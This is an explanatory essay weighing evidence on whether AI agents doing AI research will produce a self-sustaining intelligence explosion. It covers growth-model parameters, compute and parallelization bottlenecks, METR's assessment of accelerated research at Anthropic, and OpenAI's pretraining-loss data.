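| 0.1 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 7.9 |

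The feedback comes from the software. On a fixed set of computers, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many agents, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to

*A*^(*λ*−*β*)

The growth rate of *A* rises as the software improves only if *λ* is greater than *β*. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(*β*−*λ*) times as long as the one before. With *β* = 0.5 and *λ* = 0.3, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, so progress slows even though agents do all the research. If *λ* is 0.7 instead, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If the first took a year, infinitely many more would follow within another seven years, so the equation must stop being accurate at some point.

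Cunningham and colleagues argue that if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short, even full automation may not produce the intelligence explosion that Good expected.

The simple equation also assumes that every agent can do all of a researcher's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency, which is research output per unit of computing on the tasks AI can do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do. Greater efficiency is like adding more automated researchers. It doesn't help with tasks that only people can do, and by Amdahl's law those tasks increasingly limit how fast research can go.

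### Five to ten times too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam estimated that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In the simple equation, that would make *λ* between a tenth and a fifth of *β*.

He used the model of Cunningham and colleagues, but they estimated a much smaller gap themselves. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their calculation, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers imply a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents launched. Over ten points, 15% compounds to a fourfold gain and 9% to a gain of 2.4 times. On these figures, each point provides a little over half of the productivity gain required for self-sustaining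 acceleration, and that share has been rising.

Two such different answers from one model suggest that nobody has good enough data yet. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors describe its calibration as "very loose" and as a first draft. Naam accepts that he could be wrong too and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

In his figures from OpenAI, tokens per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If we treat tokens as *L* and experiments as research, *λ* is about 0.1, because 124^0.1 is about 1.6. This would put OpenAI in the bottom row of the table.

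That reading is too pessimistic if agents also made each experiment more useful, for example by planning it better. The number of experiments also depends on how many GPUs are free, so a hardware shortage could produce the same figures. However, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such measures. It also says that OpenAI's agents can now do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. The 1.6 figure therefore applies to people using agents, and agents working by themselves might do better or worse.

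In the October essay, Naam compared the gains that groups of agents have shown in experiments with the gains that forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume. He drew the curves up to 100 agents and then extended them to a billion. The longer chart shows each curve's gain as a multiple of its own gain from one agent to ten, so that only the shapes are compared. On this scale, the equation with *λ* = 0.3 reaches 3 at 100 agents and about 500 at a billion. A curve that rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in agents reaches 2 at 100 agents and 9 at a billion, and one that levels off might never reach 2.

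The experimental curves fall far below the assumed ones, by orders of magnitude at a billion agents. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues' teams of agents did no better on average than single agents, and in the physics study on Chern insulators the best score barely rose between 18 agents and 48. But as the assumed curves show, curves that look fairly similar at 100 agents can differ enormously at a billion, so a small experimental error can make the forecast hugely wrong. Naam would like more data.

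Naam's distinction between speed and intelligence is also less sharp than it sounds. The equation requires agents to find improvements sooner, but those improvements can be ordinary. If agents found a year's worth in a month, and a company used them to train its next model, the extra speed would have produced a more intelligent model. Naam's argument still holds if the loop needs conceptual breakthroughs to keep going. He thinks it might, and says whether groups of agents can produce them is the harder question.

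### When the computers run out first

AI research requires both thinking and experiments, and adding agents increases only the thinking. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that self-improvement stalls if thinking and computing power are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. In that case, the experiments can't keep up with the thinking.

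Suppose agents multiply the amount of thinking by *n*, the number of experiments stays the same, and the two matter equally. Two simple formulas for the speed-up show how much depends on the relationship between them:

easy to substitute: √*n*

complements: 2 / (1 + 1/*n*)

With 100 times as much thinking, research goes 10 times faster by the first formula and 1.98 times faster by the second. With a million times as much, the first gives 1,000 and the second still gives just under 2. (The second is Amdahl's law with a fixed share of one half.)

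A laboratory that can test 100 ideas a week will still test only 100 if agents start producing 10,000. It gains only if the agents choose better ideas to test. If five in 100 work now, doubling that success rate would yield ten working ideas a week, far fewer than the 500 expected from testing all 10,000 at the current rate. Agents are getting better at choosing. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the GPU time that the best human experts needed. But agents also run on chips, and if the supply is fixed, running more agents leaves fewer chips for experiments.

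Data could also run short. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs and training methods. Some of the better data came from smarter filtering, which agents can do, but the rest came from collecting more of the web, which agents can't replace with more reasoning. At this small scale, an agent that may edit only the training code, like the one in Karpathy's public program, is limited to the kind of improvement that contributed less.

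### The limit on working side by side

Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, objects to the form of the equation because, with any fixed *λ* above zero, it implies that enough agents could make research go arbitrarily fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a factory where robots build robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

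He therefore adds another quantity, parallelization technology, which covers whatever lets researchers divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. Anthropic's software for running teams of agents is one example. The research effort that counts is the smaller of the effort available and the effort this technology can use.

Suppose a company's current tools could support useful work by ten times as many agents as it has now. The number of agents doubles every month, while the number the tools can support doubles every three months. The number of agents reaches that limit after five months, and from then on progress depends on how fast the tools improve.

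If the tools improve at least as fast as the supply of agents grows, Trammell's model gives the same result as the usual one. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

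Part of the limit on the gains from more agents comes from the experiments. Many steps in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten any of them. The rest comes from the agents, which have to make different plans and learn from one another's results. This is harder for copies of one model because they have similar biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr.

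Agents also have advantages over people. They can start with identical knowledge of a project and share code and logs without years of training, so replacing people with agents might raise the limit a lot, but only once. Later training could also make agents more varied than any human team. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but he thinks the usual evidence for it is incomplete. In the past, there were usually fewer researchers than ways to use them, so history offers little evidence about what happens when there are more researchers than anyone can organise.

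### The best case for an explosion

The strongest evidence for compounding appeared within three weeks of Naam's essay on agent swarms. METR, given deep access to Anthropic, had spent months studying how much AI speeds up research there. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns.

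Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, took the doubling as given and asked how much more research labour it implied. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that because capabilities depend on both algorithms and the computing power used for training, algorithms must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast as before if only they sped up. Finding algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these combine as in the square-root formula, labour must have grown by the square of that speed-up, or four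 to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she thinks the figure may be about ten by now. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about 12 times.

This is hard to reconcile with a *λ* of 0.1, which would require about 1,000 times as much labour to double the speed of research. But Cotra is describing faster researchers, not more of them. She compares the effect to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside, and she doubts that Anthropic could have matched it no matter how many people it hired. Speeding up each researcher's work avoids most of the problems of dividing it among more people. So it is quite possible that agents speed up research a lot by shortening each step, while the ten-thousandth agent adds almost nothing.

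Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, breaks the loop into three links. Better AI models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its links, so one very weak link can make the whole loop weak.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now thinks the link from models to labour is much stronger than he had believed. He is also more confident in the link from labour to effort, because extra labour has roughly doubled the pace even though growth in computing power didn't accelerate. That counts against the strictest view of bottlenecks. Under the complements formula, for instance, even infinite labour could barely have doubled the pace. He raised his estimate of the last link a little.

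Davidson still considers an explosion "far from inevitable". Computing power could become the limit later, especially if some of the best algorithms show their value only in larger training runs. Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

### OpenAI's sudden improvement

Later in November, OpenAI released data with an even sharper break. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has at each step, so lower is better. Its logarithm is the model's average log-loss.

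Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the results for 13 models on unseen code from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

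The ratio is so large partly because the earlier progress was so slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because OpenAI was making nearly all its progress in later stages of training. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes an explanation that needs no agents. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used computing power that was already available. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat. Mowshowitz also reports that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits it had little unseen data to test on.

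A sevenfold change in loss doesn't mean a sevenfold change in ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR sees no matching break in two indices of overall capability and hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use extra output.

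Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December with his own company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he reports that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. This supports the case for an explosion, which relies on software improving without ever-larger training runs. But it doesn't show how many of these algorithms came from agents, and Kaplan thinks computing power may still be the most important resource for AI research.

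### How much to credit to the agents

The pace of AI progress has nearly doubled before, at a time when agents did little research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores started rising 90% faster around April 2024, about when developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic's acceleration may be a delayed version of OpenAI's. OpenAI's models sped up in 2024, while Anthropic's didn't until late 2025. On this reading, each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once and was otherwise fairly steady. If reasoning had caused one doubling and agents another, we might expect the frontier to be moving four times as fast as it did at first, and it isn't.

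According to Cotra, METR accepts that several causes may have started Anthropic's acceleration, but thinks AI is probably the main reason it has continued. That is plausible, since a one-off discovery should lose its effect as the easy gains run out, but METR's specific reasons are redacted. On the public evidence, agents have probably made research at Anthropic considerably faster and could account for most of the doubling. OpenAI's sevenfold figure adds little evidence that agents speed up research, because a recovery in pretraining would explain it about as well.

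Even if agents caused the whole doubling, the gains may not be compounding. In the growth model, a loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed progress up to a new steady pace, as long as companies keep adding hardware. If the gains were compounding, the pace would keep rising even if hardware growth didn't speed up. A single doubling is consistent with either pattern.

Naam was therefore probably wrong in September to see no signs of acceleration, but he could still be right that the loop can't yet sustain itself. He says he would have to revise his view of agent swarms if agents became much better at dividing up problems, and he treats newly released data from Anthropic as a natural experiment that could change his mind.

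Trammell proposes a more direct test. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and the same amount of time. Keeping the time fixed separates the gains from running more agents in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding ideas, since a long project would mix the two. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.
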